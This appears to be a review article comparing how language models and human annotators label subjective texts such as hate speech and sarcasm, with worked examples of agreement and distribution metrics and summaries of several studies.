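# Do language models and human annotators see the same text differently? Evidence from subjective labelling tasks

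## What is a subjective labelling task, and what counts as a difference in perspective?

Text annotation means labelling texts, for example as toxic or harmless, polite or rude, angry or sad. Social scientists count these labels to study what people write, and engineers use them to train and test software, including the filters that moderate online comments. People used to do nearly all of this work, but language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text, now do much of it. It is hard to tell whether this switch changes the labels for a quality such as toxicity, because people often disagree about what is toxic.

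*Agreeing to Disagree* (Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues, 2021) includes the tweet "Set fire to Fox News (metaphorically)", slightly reworded so that nobody could trace the original. Five people judged whether it was offensive; three chose "not offensive" and two chose "offensive".

Each of the five was an annotator, a person or model that assigns labels to texts. They worked from a codebook, the written definitions and rules for using the labels. This one defined offensive language as, roughly, rude, violent or vulgar wording meant to insult or debase a person or group. Most projects then reduce the annotators' votes to a gold label, a single label that later users treat as correct, usually by majority vote. The tweet's gold label is therefore "not offensive". Its label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label, preserves the disagreement that the gold label omits (60%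 not offensive, 40% offensive). A model can also have a label distribution, in which the shares are probabilities.

Splits like this were common. Of the 10,753 tweets in the collection, about 43% got the same label from all five annotators, 29% split four to one and 28% split three to two. So for more than a quarter of the tweets, one changed vote would have flipped the gold label. Carelessness probably explains little of this disagreement. In every batch of five tweets, Leonardelli and colleagues hid one on which three linguists had agreed. They discarded the batch if the worker got that tweet wrong, and dropped workers who scored below 70% on these checks. When the researchers read the three-to-two tweets, they found missing context, anger with no clear target, and many rhetorical questions.

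In a subjective labelling task, such as judging offensiveness, careful annotators can give the same text different labels without any of them being mistaken. Many texts in such a task are still clear, such as the 43% that annotators labelled unanimously.

### From noise to information

For a long time researchers treated disagreement between annotators as noise. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces this approach to a statistical method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979. The method assumes that every text has one true but hidden label, estimates how often each annotator misreports it, and uses those estimates to infer the most likely true label. This is sensible for "Does this image contain a bird?", an example from *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022), but much less so for "Is this comment toxic?", where the method makes an annotator with a minority view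 look unreliable.

Plank proposed the term "human label variation" for disagreement that reflects real differences in how annotators read a text, not carelessness. Plank chose "variation" to leave open whether the competing labels can all be correct, since "disagreement" suggests they cannot. Perspectivism preserves this variation by keeping every annotator's label instead of merging them into one gold label. *Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a weak form, in which a project only collects and analyses the separate labels, from a strong form that also uses them to train or test models.

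*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition that included a dataset of sarcasm ratings. In one item, a person walks into a room, Steve says "hi!", and the reply is "hi". Four annotators rated the reply's sarcasm 1, 3, 1 and 2 on a scale from 1 to 6. Competitors could predict the distribution of ratings (half on 1, a quarter each on 2 and 3) or each annotator's rating. The distribution doesn't show who gave which rating, so only the individual ratings can reveal that one annotator hears sarcasm everywhere.

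Keeping every label also means keeping the mistakes. Xu and Jurgens cite work by Abercrombie and colleagues in which annotators contradicted their own earlier answers around 25% of the time across four tasks. Raw disagreement among annotators is therefore a mixture of variation and error. *Why Don't You Do It Right?* (2023) classifies the reasons for disagreement, including subjectivity, sloppiness and missing context. According to Xu and Jurgens, subjectivity was the main reason in offensive-language data.

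### Asking for a view or asking for a rule

Whether two labels really conflict depends on what the annotators had to judge. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of project. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, as in a survey. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply one written rule, such as a platform's content policy, and are discouraged from using personal judgement.

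To show how much this matters, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators:

| What the group received | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% |
| A question about whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% |
| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% |

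The figures are low partly because the 200 posts chosen had all split an earlier set of annotators two to one. Even so, giving annotators a short definition of hate speech (abusive, and aimed at a protected group or its members) produced no more agreement than asking them for their feelings. Annotators with little guidance apparently fall back on their own views, whichever question they are asked.

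Many datasets fall in this middle ground. The annotators of the Fox News tweet had to say whether they would find it offensive, which sounds like a request for a personal view, but they also received a one-paragraph definition and an instruction to set their own opinions aside. Röttger and colleagues warn that such datasets neither capture people's beliefs properly nor encode one belief consistently.

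A mismatch between a model's label and the annotators' labels means different things in different datasets. If the annotators gave their personal views, a model's label that few of them share is unusual but hard to call wrong. If they applied a detailed rule, a mismatch means that the model or some of the annotators misapplied it, or that the rule has a gap.

### Language models as annotators

To get labels from a model, a researcher writes a prompt, which normally contains the instructions, the permitted labels and the text to be judged. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, gave ChatGPT the same codebook that their research assistants had used. They sent each tweet in a new chat so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. Labelling from instructions alone, as in this study, is called zero-shot labelling. In few-shot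 labelling, the prompt also contains some labelled examples. Pavlovic and Poesio (2024), in *The Effectiveness of LLMs as Annotators*, compared twelve studies and found no consistent gain from adding examples.

Most models in this work are instruction-tuned, which means their developers trained them to follow instructions after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. A base model has only been pretrained, and it continues whatever text it receives.

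The researcher also picks a temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. In Gilardi and colleagues' tests, two runs of ChatGPT gave the same label 91% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 97% at 0.2, while two trained annotators agreed 79% of the time and two crowd workers 56%. Two runs of one model are closer to one person answering twice than to two people answering independently, so we can learn little from their consistency about how well the model covers a range of views.

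Gilardi and colleagues also reported that ChatGPT was on average about 25 percentage points more accurate than crowd workers, at roughly a thirtieth of the cost, and this result did a lot to popularise models as annotators. The tasks mostly concerned relevance, topic, stance and framing. Accuracy meant agreement with trained annotators, counted only on texts where two of them had agreed, so the comparison left out the texts on which careful readers disagree.

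A model usually gives a single label for each text, and ten of the twelve studies that Pavlovic and Poesio compared assumed that each text had one correct label. To get a distribution of labels instead, researchers commonly either read off the probabilities that the model assigns to each label or ask the model to state percentages in its answer. Pavlovic and Poesio asked GPT-3.5 for percentages on four datasets of offensive, abusive or sexist language, and its answers clustered heavily at 80/20 and 20/80. These percentages were estimates of how human opinion would divide. Estimating how a group would judge a text, instead of giving one's own judgement, is called perspective-taking, and a model may do it well or badly regardless of how it labels texts when asked directly. In sociodemographic prompting, researchers instead tell the model to answer as a person of a stated gender, age, race,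 education or other background.

### Four explanations for a mismatch

Suppose a model labels the Fox News tweet "offensive" and an annotator labels it "not offensive". Either of them may have made a mistake, the tweet or the codebook may be ambiguous, or the two may be applying different standards to a text whose meaning is clear. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) make similar distinctions in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, a study of how annotators judge whether AI outputs are safe. They point out that mistakes call for training and quality control, ambiguity for a clearer codebook, and a clash of values for a decision about whose views should count.

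**The model may have erred**, perhaps by relying on "set fire" and ignoring "metaphorically". Evidence of an error would be a label that the codebook plainly rules out, or one that independent people with the same instructions hardly ever choose. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) builds the second check into a procedure for tasks with ordered labels. Two new annotators, who had no part in making the gold labels, label texts using the model's instructions. If they miss the gold label by one step on a share *h* of texts, and the model does so on a share *m*, the procedure attributes a fraction *h*/(*h* + *m*) of the model's one-step errors to the task itself. With *h* at 20% and *m* at 30%, it attributes two fifths of those errors (12 percentage points) to the task and the rest (18 points) to the model. The procedure repeats the calculation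 separately for errors of two steps or more, which are more likely to reflect a misunderstanding of the concept.

The split is rough because it uses overall error rates, which do not show whether the model and the people mislabelled the same texts. If a model errs exactly as often as people, the split still attributes half of its errors to the model. The model's share can also include both plain mistakes and labels that depart from the gold label because the model consistently applies a different standard.

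**The annotator made a mistake.** The best evidence of this is that the annotator later retracts the label. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first makes the second true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The annotators wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later they judged all the reasons, including their own, without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason for it. One pair combined a sentence about a newspaper insert that might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents with the statement that inserts can cost as much as $5. An annotator had marked the statement false but later withdrew that label because a low price doesn't show what the highest price is, although two other annotators accepted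 the original reason. By this criterion, 129 of the 878 distinct labels were errors. The remaining labels averaged 1.5 per pair, so a good deal of variation remained after the errors were removed.

Checks of this kind can show that some of a model's apparent errors are annotator errors. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reports a manual review of the cases where models and annotators differed. The annotators were wrong in 10 of 35 cases for OpenAI's o3-mini and in 13 of 31 for GPT-4o, and most of the rest were model errors. Nobody reviewed the cases where model and annotator agreed, so any errors they shared would have been missed.

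**The text or the codebook is ambiguous.** Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, give the example of "take this bitch out", which could be an abusive threat or a plan to walk the dog, and the reader lacks the information to decide. The codebook for the Fox News tweet covered insults to an individual or group but didn't specify whether a television channel counts. If ambiguity causes models and people to disagree, people should also disagree with each other on the same texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) does find that models and people disagree mostly where people disagree with each other.

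However, a split among people is weak evidence that a text is ambiguous, because people also split over texts that everyone understands. Khurana and colleagues call such texts polyphonic. For example, "I hate boomers" is clear, but readers differ over whether a generation can be a target of hate speech. One way to tell ambiguity from disagreement is to ask each annotator for the whole range of ratings they would accept, as in *Judgment Sieve* (2023). Wide ranges point to ambiguity, while ranges at different places on the scale point to disagreement between people who may each be quite sure. According to *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), extra context reduces individual readers' uncertainty, while deliberation reduces disagreement between them.

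A model and an annotator may label a tweet differently because they apply different standards. The model's label might fit a standard on which violent wording is offensive even as a figure of speech, while the annotator minds only if somebody is the target. One tweet cannot establish this. The evidence would be a systematic difference, which is a gap between model and human labels that recurs in the same direction for a given label, dataset or group. In this example, the model would mark violent metaphors as offensive more often than people do, across many tweets and repeated runs. Recurrence is necessary but not sufficient, since a model that regularly takes irony literally will also produce a gap in one direction. A difference in standards counts as a difference in perspective only if it recurs in a pattern after checks for error and ambiguity.

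Ambiguity cannot always be clearly separated from a difference in perspective. Oesterling and colleagues mention a rule that AI outputs should encourage "a sense of brotherhood". The wording is vague, but making it precise requires choosing whose idea of brotherhood to adopt, which turns the ambiguity into a conflict of values.

Their method also shows what it can mean to attribute a perspective to a model. For each annotator, human or machine, they fit a small statistical model that predicts "safe" or "unsafe" from the concepts present in a text, such as a mention of ammunition. The fitted model approximates the implicit rules behind that annotator's labels. They work from labels because the reasons that people and language models give for their own decisions are often unreliable. "Perspective" in this sense means a pattern in labels. Saying that a language model has a stricter perspective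 than most people on violent metaphors does not imply that it takes offence or experiences anything when it processes one.

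## How is the difference between model and human labels measured?

Two sets of labels can look similar or different depending on how researchers compare them. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), agreement among human judges of chatbot answers is 0.827 on one measure and 0.478 on another.

An invented example helps to show what the common measures do. Suppose 100 comments have gold labels, 10 of them "toxic" and 90 "harmless", and three models label the same comments:

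| Model | Toxic comments found | Harmless comments flagged | Accuracy | F1 | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| C | 10 of 10 | 20 of 90 | 80% | 0.50 | 0.41 |

### Accuracy against a gold label

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the model's label matches the gold label. When one label dominates, a useless annotator can score well by always choosing it, as Model A does by never flagging anything. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which proposes a test of whether a model can replace human annotators, describes a dataset in which an annotator who always answered "5" would be 89% accurate.

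F1 avoids this problem by leaving out the comments that are harmless in both the model's labels and the gold labels. For the label "toxic" it equals 2 × hits / (2 × hits + misses + false alarms). Model A scores zero. Models B and C both score 0.50, even though B flags as many comments as are toxic in the gold labels and C flags three times as many.

Accuracy and F1 both treat the gold label as the truth. If five annotators split three to two, a model's label counts as correct only if it matches the majority's. Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021) point out in *Cross-replication Reliability* that accuracy can never reach 100% when the gold labels are unreliable.

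### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares two annotators and subtracts the matches that their label frequencies alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Model B's labels and the gold labels are each "toxic" for 10% of comments. By chance, both would be "toxic" for 1% of comments (0.1 × 0.1) and "harmless" for 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so chance agreement is 0.82. Observed agreement is 0.90, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. For Model A, chance agreement and observed agreement are both 0.90, so kappa is zero.

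Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha works with any number of annotators, with missing labels and with ordered scales. It pools everyone's labels to calculate the expected disagreement. For Model B, two labels picked at random from the pool differ about 18% of the time, so alpha is about 1 − 0.10/0.18, close to 0.45. Pooling makes the annotators interchangeable, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies. Model C, which overuses "toxic", has a kappa of 0.41 and an alpha of 0.38.

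Both measures can be low when raw agreement is high. If toxic and harmless comments were equally common, 90% agreement would give a kappa of 0.80 instead of 0.44. The three coders in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* agreed 90% of the time on whether political texts raised commercial issues and 88% on whether texts concerned fiscal policy. Alpha was 0.73 for fiscal policy but only 0.37 for commercial issues, because few texts raised them. With only 100 texts per topic, changing one label could change alpha a lot when the label was rare. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), experts agreed 92.6% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.067.

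Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some prefer measures that assume all labels are equally likely. One of these, PABAK, equals 2 × agreement − 1 when there are two labels, and it raises the experts' score from 0.067 to 0.853. But PABAK would also give Model A 0.80. The low kappa is useful to a researcher studying toxic comments because, of the 15 comments labelled toxic by Model B or in the gold labels, five are labelled toxic in both.

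Kappa and alpha don't show the direction of a disagreement. Models B and C have nearly the same kappa, even though B's mistakes cancel out and C's are all in the same direction. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers designed these measures to catch random human mistakes, whereas models tend to repeat the same errors.

### Why human agreement has to be the baseline

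A kappa of 0.44 may be poor for one task and about as good as one could hope for on another. A scale from 1977 calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and higher ones "almost perfect", and journals typically expect at least 0.6. Wong and colleagues consider such thresholds unreasonable for subjective tasks, and note that agreement on the toxicity of online discussions usually falls between 0.2 and 0.4. Comparing the model's agreement with people to people's agreement with each other is more useful than applying a fixed threshold.

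A model can seem to outperform people if researchers compare it with the majority label but compare people one to one. Suppose each annotator independently has an 80% chance of giving the more common reading of a two-label text. Two annotators then agree 68% of the time. The majority vote of three gives the common reading about 90% of the time, so a fourth annotator agrees with that vote 74% of the time. A model with the same 80% chance would therefore seem to beat people by six points. *k-Rater Reliability* (2022) makes the general point that combined ratings are more reliable than single ones. A fair baseline leaves one person out and compares both that person and the model with the remaining annotators.

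*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds the model to the human pool and computes alpha for the mixed group. The result depends on the size of the pool. If people agree with each other 80% of the time and with the model 60% of the time, adding the model lowers average pairwise agreement to 70% in a pool of three people, but only to 76% in a pool of nine.

An overall average can also make a model look better than it is when people disagree about many of the texts. Elangovan and colleagues show this with a labeller that answers at random. When two people disagree about a text with two possible labels, their agreement is zero, but the random labeller must match one of them, so it does better than people on such texts. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for texts with high and low human agreement. In one dataset of sentence pairs, alpha was 0.70 among people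 and 0.72 between the human majority and a model's majority answer, which looks like parity. On the 58% of pairs that people had labelled unanimously, the model's alpha was 0.83, compared with 1.00 among people.

The 1.00 is too strict a standard, though, because the researchers selected pairs on which all the annotators agreed. A sixth annotator would probably have disagreed on some of them. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* avoids this problem by sorting texts by whether two coders agree and keeping a third coder's label for the comparison.

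### Comparing two pools of raters

Cross-replication reliability, or xRR, builds the human baseline into the measure. Wong and colleagues developed it to compare groups of people who had labelled the same items. It starts with cross-kappa, which uses only pairs with one rater from each pool:

cross-kappa = 1 − (disagreement on the same text / disagreement on texts paired at random)

If people and models disagree on 30% of same-text pairs and 41% of random pairs, cross-kappa is 1 − 0.30/0.41, or 0.27. This seems low, but raters who disagree within their own pool cannot agree closely with another pool. The normalised version allows for this:

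normalised cross-kappa = cross-kappa / √(reliability of pool 1 × reliability of pool 2)

With internal reliabilities of 0.36 and 0.81, the square root of their product is 0.54, and the result is 0.27/0.54 = 0.50. A value of 1 would mean that the pools differ no more than expected from the noise within each. At 0.50, a good part of the gap remains after accounting for that noise.

Their own data, ratings of facial expressions in videos by people in three cities, contain both kinds of case. Raters in Mexico City hardly agreed with those in Budapest on "awe" (cross-kappa 0.08), but raters within each city hardly agreed either (0.12 in both), and the normalised value was 0.69. For "contentment", raters within Mexico City and within Kuala Lumpur were fairly consistent (internal reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.64), but the two groups had different ideas of contentment, and cross-kappa was slightly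 below zero. We would expect the same pattern from a model whose standard differs from people's.

The division inflates the normalised value when a pool of models has low internal reliability. For example, with cross-kappa at 0.27 and human reliability at 0.36, the normalised value is 0.46 if the model pool consists of repeated runs of one model, with a reliability of 0.96. It rises to about 1.0 if the pool consists of three different models with a reliability of 0.20, so the models appear to match people perfectly because they disagree so much among themselves.

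### Distances between label distributions

All these measures compare single labels. When 60% of people call a comment harmless and 40% call it toxic, a model that always answers "harmless" matches the gold label but shows none of the disagreement. Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the whole distributions. For human shares *p* and model shares *q*, it measures how far each is from their average *m*:

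JSD = ½ Σ *p* log₂(*p*/*m*) + ½ Σ *q* log₂(*q*/*m*)

Here *p* is (0.6, 0.4), *q* is (1, 0) and *m* is (0.8, 0.2). The human term in the formula is 0.151 and the model term is 0.322, so their average is 0.24. Identical distributions score 0 and distributions with no label in common score 1.

A simpler measure is Manhattan distance, which adds up the gaps between shares (0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 in this example). Leonardelli and colleagues used it for irony labels in their 2025 competition on learning from disagreement. Earlier editions used cross-entropy, which the organisers dropped because of its counterintuitive properties. For instance, a model that correctly predicts a 60/40 split gets a cross-entropy of 0.97, not zero, and a model that gives no probability to a label somebody chose gets an infinite score.

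Researchers also compare label entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which is 0.97 for a 60/40 split and 0 for a unanimous text. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) correlates human and model entropy across texts to test whether a model's answers vary most where people disagree most. Entropy doesn't depend on which label is ahead, so 60/40 and 40/60 splits have the same entropy.

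JSD ignores the order of the labels. If everyone rates a comment 1 out of 5, a model that answers 2 and a model that answers 5 both have a JSD of 1. Earth mover's distance, also called Wasserstein distance, measures how far ratings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is 1 for the first model and 4 for the second. Suppose four people give two 2s and two 3s, while four model answers are 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both means are 2.5. To match the model's answers, both 2s must move down to 1 and one 3 must move up to 5, which takes four steps across four ratings, a distance of 1.0. Comparing the means would miss that the people's ratings are close together while the model's range from one end of the scale to the other.

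The calculation assumes that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, which may not hold for opinions. Correlation has a different weakness on ordered scales, because two sets of ratings can correlate perfectly even when one is always higher (James, 2026, *Counting on Consensus*). For example, if a model answers 3, 4 and 5 where people answer 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is 1.

### Direction, annotators and texts

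The signed rate difference shows whether a model overuses or underuses a label, which distances cannot show because they are never negative. Inoshita and colleagues compute it for each label as the model's average share minus the human average share. In the opening example, it is −10 percentage points for Model A on "toxic", zero for B and +20 for C. If each annotator's label shares add up to 100%, the differences across all labels must add up to zero. A model that underuses "neutral" must therefore overuse some emotion, so researchers shouldn't interpret the two gaps as separate findings. The difference can also be zero when a model makes many errors that cancel out, as with Model B, so researchers also need a measure that compares labels text by text.

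Regression can show for whom and on which texts a model differs. The researcher takes every pair of a model label and one person's label, records whether they match, and estimates how the odds of a match depend on the person's traits and the text's traits:

log-odds of a match = baseline + effects of annotator traits + effects of text traits

The text traits matter because annotators usually label different texts, which can create a gap between groups. Suppose a model matches everyone's labels 90% of the time on clear texts and 50% on unclear ones. If half the women's texts are clear but only a quarter of the men's are, the model will match 70% of women's labels and 60% of men's. Including clarity in the regression removes this apparent effect of gender. Researchers usually also let the baseline vary by person and by text, since labels from the same annotator are not independent.

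The Rasch model, which comes from educational testing, puts texts and raters on a common scale. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies it to language models that rate hate speech. In the simplest form, the log-odds that a rater calls a comment hateful equal the comment's hatefulness minus the rater's threshold. The probability is 50% for a comment at the threshold and 73% for a comment one unit above it. A language model's threshold then describes how strict its labels are, after allowing for the comments it received. This only works if raters have texts in common, and the corpus in *Rating the Raters* has 70 comments with more than 200 annotations each.

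### Three to five people are a noisy target

Few datasets have close to 200 annotations per text. Most have three to five, which give only a rough estimate of how a population's labels would split.

Suppose the population would split 60/40 on a comment and a model predicts exactly 60/40. A random panel of five people reproduces that split only 35% of the time, and 32% of the time its majority goes the other way. Averaged over all possible panels, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the model's prediction and the panel's labels is about 0.05 for panels of five and about 0.09 for panels of three. Researchers who take zero as the target will count this sampling noise as model error.

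Comparing two human panels shows how much distance sampling noise alone produces. Two panels of five from the same population have an average JSD of about 0.09 on this comment. A model that always gives the majority label would average about 0.26, clearly worse than a second panel. The perfect model does better than a second panel because its prediction contains no sampling noise, so a model that only matches the human baseline may still have room to improve.

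Some measures need more people than others. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) drew smaller panels from sentence pairs with 100 annotations each. Entropy estimated from 3 people correlated at 0.44 with entropy from all 100, rising to 0.74 with 10 people and 0.85 with 20. Very small panels are less reliable because their members can all agree by chance. When people split 60/40 on a text, three of them will agree unanimously 28% of the time, which makes a contested text look clear.

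Kohli also trained models on these smaller panels. Three annotators per text gave 81% of the attainable improvement in matching the human distributions, but only 51% of the attainable improvement in identifying which texts people disagree about. The improvement in identifying those texts levelled off only at 20 to 50 annotators. A weak correlation between model and human entropy in a dataset with three labels per text is therefore partly due to the small number of labels.

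When there are few labels, Elangovan and colleagues suggest grouping texts by their median human rating, or by the most common label if the labels have no order, and comparing all human ratings with all model ratings within each group. This gives larger samples, but it can hide a few texts that people all rate 1 and the model rates 4.

### Why repeated runs are not a sample of people

A researcher can have a model label the same text as many times as the budget allows. Inoshita and colleagues collected 40 answers per text from each model, at four temperatures, and used the share of answers for each label as the model's distribution. They note that this variation in a model's answers is not the same as disagreement among people.

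Temperature rescales a model's existing probabilities. If a model gives "harmless" 99% and "toxic" 1% at a temperature of 1, doubling the temperature changes this to about 91% and 9%. The change is the same for every text with those starting probabilities, whether people would agree on the label or be evenly divided. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) reports that model answers stayed highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. *Modeling the human lexicon under temperature variations* (2026) compared 100 runs of each model with 100 people on word associations and found that the runs varied less than the people at every temperature tested.

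Repeated runs of one model can't stand in for a set of annotators, even if they split 60/40 wherever people do. An annotator who readily hears sarcasm does so across texts, but run 7 on one text has no such connection to run 7 on another, so the runs contain no individual points of view to recover. Forty runs also describe only that model's distribution more precisely, without adding independent evidence about how models in general label a text.

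Using several different models adds more real variation, but the models are still not a sample of any human population, and they can agree very little with each other.

### A test case: hate speech in English and Spanish

In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) compared several of these measures. They asked whether models that look unreliable under kappa look better under xRR, and whether unreliable labels can still be useful for comparing classifiers, the programs that sort posts into hateful and not hateful.

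One study used a Spanish dataset and two English ones, keeping only posts with exactly three human labels. Three small models formed the second pool of annotators: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo and a version of Llama trained on outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The prompt described a content moderation system and required the answer "True" for hate speech or "False" otherwise, but did not define hate speech.

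| | DETESTS (Spanish) | HateXplain (English) | Measuring Hate Speech (English) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 9,906 | 20,109 | 9,133 |
| Average kappa between two people | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Kappa with human majority: Nemo | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Kappa with human majority: Llama | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Kappa with human majority: DeepSeek | 0.04 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Normalised cross-kappa, all models and people | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
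| Rank correlation: Nemo | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Rank correlation: Llama | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Rank correlation: DeepSeek | 0.89 | 0.42 | −0.75 |

The models agreed little with people on individual posts. Nemo reached fair agreement, and the other two agreed at close to chance level. Piot and colleagues interpret the normalised cross-kappa of 0.36 to 0.41 more positively, as a sign that the models partly follow human patterns but remain well short of human reliability.

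Even this normalised value may overstate how well the models and humans agree, because the formula divides by the three models' low agreement with each other, an average kappa of 0.17 to 0.24. The published figures imply that cross-kappa was only about 0.12 to 0.15 before normalisation. The result also depends on which measure of internal agreement is used. Fleiss's kappa, a version for several raters that pools label frequencies as alpha does, was slightly negative for the models on both English datasets, so using it in the formula would require the square root of a negative number.

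On HateXplain, Nemo mostly overflagged, missing 620 hateful posts and wrongly flagging 7,175, while Llama mostly underflagged, missing 2,794 and wrongly flagging 691. Llama's kappa was given as 0.03, but these counts imply about 0.54 if they cover the whole dataset, which has about 5,900 hateful posts. Llama's near-chance results therefore deserve some caution. DeepSeek's do too, because its developers trained it to reason before answering and the experiment allowed it only one word. The models also received no definition of hate speech, so some of the gap between their labels and the human ones may come from different instructions.

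For the ranking experiment, the researchers started with an imaginary classifier that reproduced the human majority labels perfectly, then made worse versions by flipping a growing share of its answers at random. They scored every version by F1 against the human labels and again against each model's labels. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, the share of classifier pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Nemo's labels reproduced the human ranking almost exactly. Llama's mostly reproduced it too, although the F1 scores differed by more than 0.3 on average. DeepSeek's labels nearly reversed the ranking on one dataset.

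Poor labels can still rank classifiers correctly. Suppose a model's labels match the human ones on 60% of posts, and the classifiers' errors are independent of the model's. A classifier that is 90% accurate by human labels scores 58% by the model's labels (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4), and one that is 80% accurate scores 56%. The gap shrinks from ten points to two, but the order stays the same. If the model matches people on fewer than half the posts, the order reverses. F1 behaves a little differently from accuracy, but DeepSeek's reversal did occur on the dataset where its kappa was below zero.

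Random flips guarantee this independence, but real classifiers don't, since they may well miss the same veiled insults as the model whose labels are used to score them. For example, suppose a model mislabels 40 of 100 posts. One classifier makes 20 errors, all among those 40, and another makes 10, all among the other 60. The second is more accurate when scored against human labels (90% to 80%), but the first scores higher against the model's labels (80% to 50%). Piot and colleagues advise checking that a model's ranking matches the human one on the target dataset before relying on it, and that check needs to use the real classifiers.

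## Do models disagree with people more than people disagree with each other?

When labelling political texts, recent models disagree with people about as often as people disagree with each other. The best evidence comes from *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, in which Kentaro Nakamura, Jing Ling Tan and George Yean compared models, doctoral students and crowd workers using the same codebooks. They argue that a human label shouldn't automatically take precedence over a model's when the two differ. Their data support a narrower claim, because a model's labels can always lean in one direction even if it disagrees with people no more often than they disagree with each other, and on the same texts.

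### Fourteen tasks with identical instructions

Nakamura and colleagues used 14 published studies that classified political texts. They took one yes-or-no question and 100 random texts from each study. One question was whether a passage of a UN speech presents climate change as a security threat. Most of the studies had no published codebook, so the researchers had GPT-5.5 draft one from each article and corrected the drafts themselves.

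Thirteen models, from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the texts. The researchers, three doctoral students trained in political science, labelled them too. The researchers didn't discuss difficult cases with each other, because the models would have had no access to any shared understanding they reached.

Agreement among the three coders varied enormously. Alpha was 0.87 for whether a campaign message attacks the opponent, but −0.02 for whether a parliamentary speech uses emotive language, which means that they agreed no more than chance would predict. The researchers therefore reported the seven tasks with an alpha above 0.4 separately from the other seven:

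| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among the three coders | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between a model and a coder (all models except Mistral 7B) | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
| Texts on which the coders were unanimous / split | 565 / 135 | 440 / 260 |
| Disagreement among models where coders were unanimous | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models where coders split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

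On the less reliable tasks, the models agreed with the coders slightly more than the coders agreed with each other. This can easily happen when a model gives the more common reading more consistently than individual coders do. In the earlier example, people who each gave the common reading 80% of the time agreed with each other on 68% of texts. A model that always gave that reading would agree with each of them on 80%. A model that departed from it on a fifth of the texts could still reach 68%, so matching the human figure is not a very demanding test.

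The result also depends on which people the models are compared with. The researchers recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, and each labelled 20 texts from one task. Half were the texts on which the models had agreed most, and half were those on which they had agreed least. On these texts, average alpha with the three coders was 0.33 for the models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, and the models had the higher alpha in 11 of the 14 tasks.

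### The same texts divide people and models

The last two rows of the table use Gini impurity, which is 2*p*(1 − *p*) when a share *p* of the models answers "yes". This is the chance that two models picked at random give different labels (allowing the same model to be picked twice), so it ranges from 0 when all the models agree to 0.5 when they split evenly. In the more reliable tasks, it rose from 0.075 to 0.250 on texts that split the coders.

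A second test held out one coder and sorted the texts by whether the other two agreed. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched the held-out coder on 89% of texts where the other two agreed and 66% where they didn't, compared with 81% and 65% in the less reliable tasks. The published agreement rates imply that the held-out coder matched an agreeing pair about 92% of the time in the more reliable tasks and 81% in the less reliable ones. The average model was about three points behind a human coder in the more reliable tasks and level with one in the less reliable tasks.

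Other groups of people tended to disagree about the same texts. Crowd workers disagreed more where the three coders split (Gini impurity of 0.37) than where they were unanimous (0.27). Five specialists with doctorates labelled texts from two of the tasks. They agreed with each other 93% of the time where the models agreed and 60% where the models disagreed, though each figure is based on only 20 texts.

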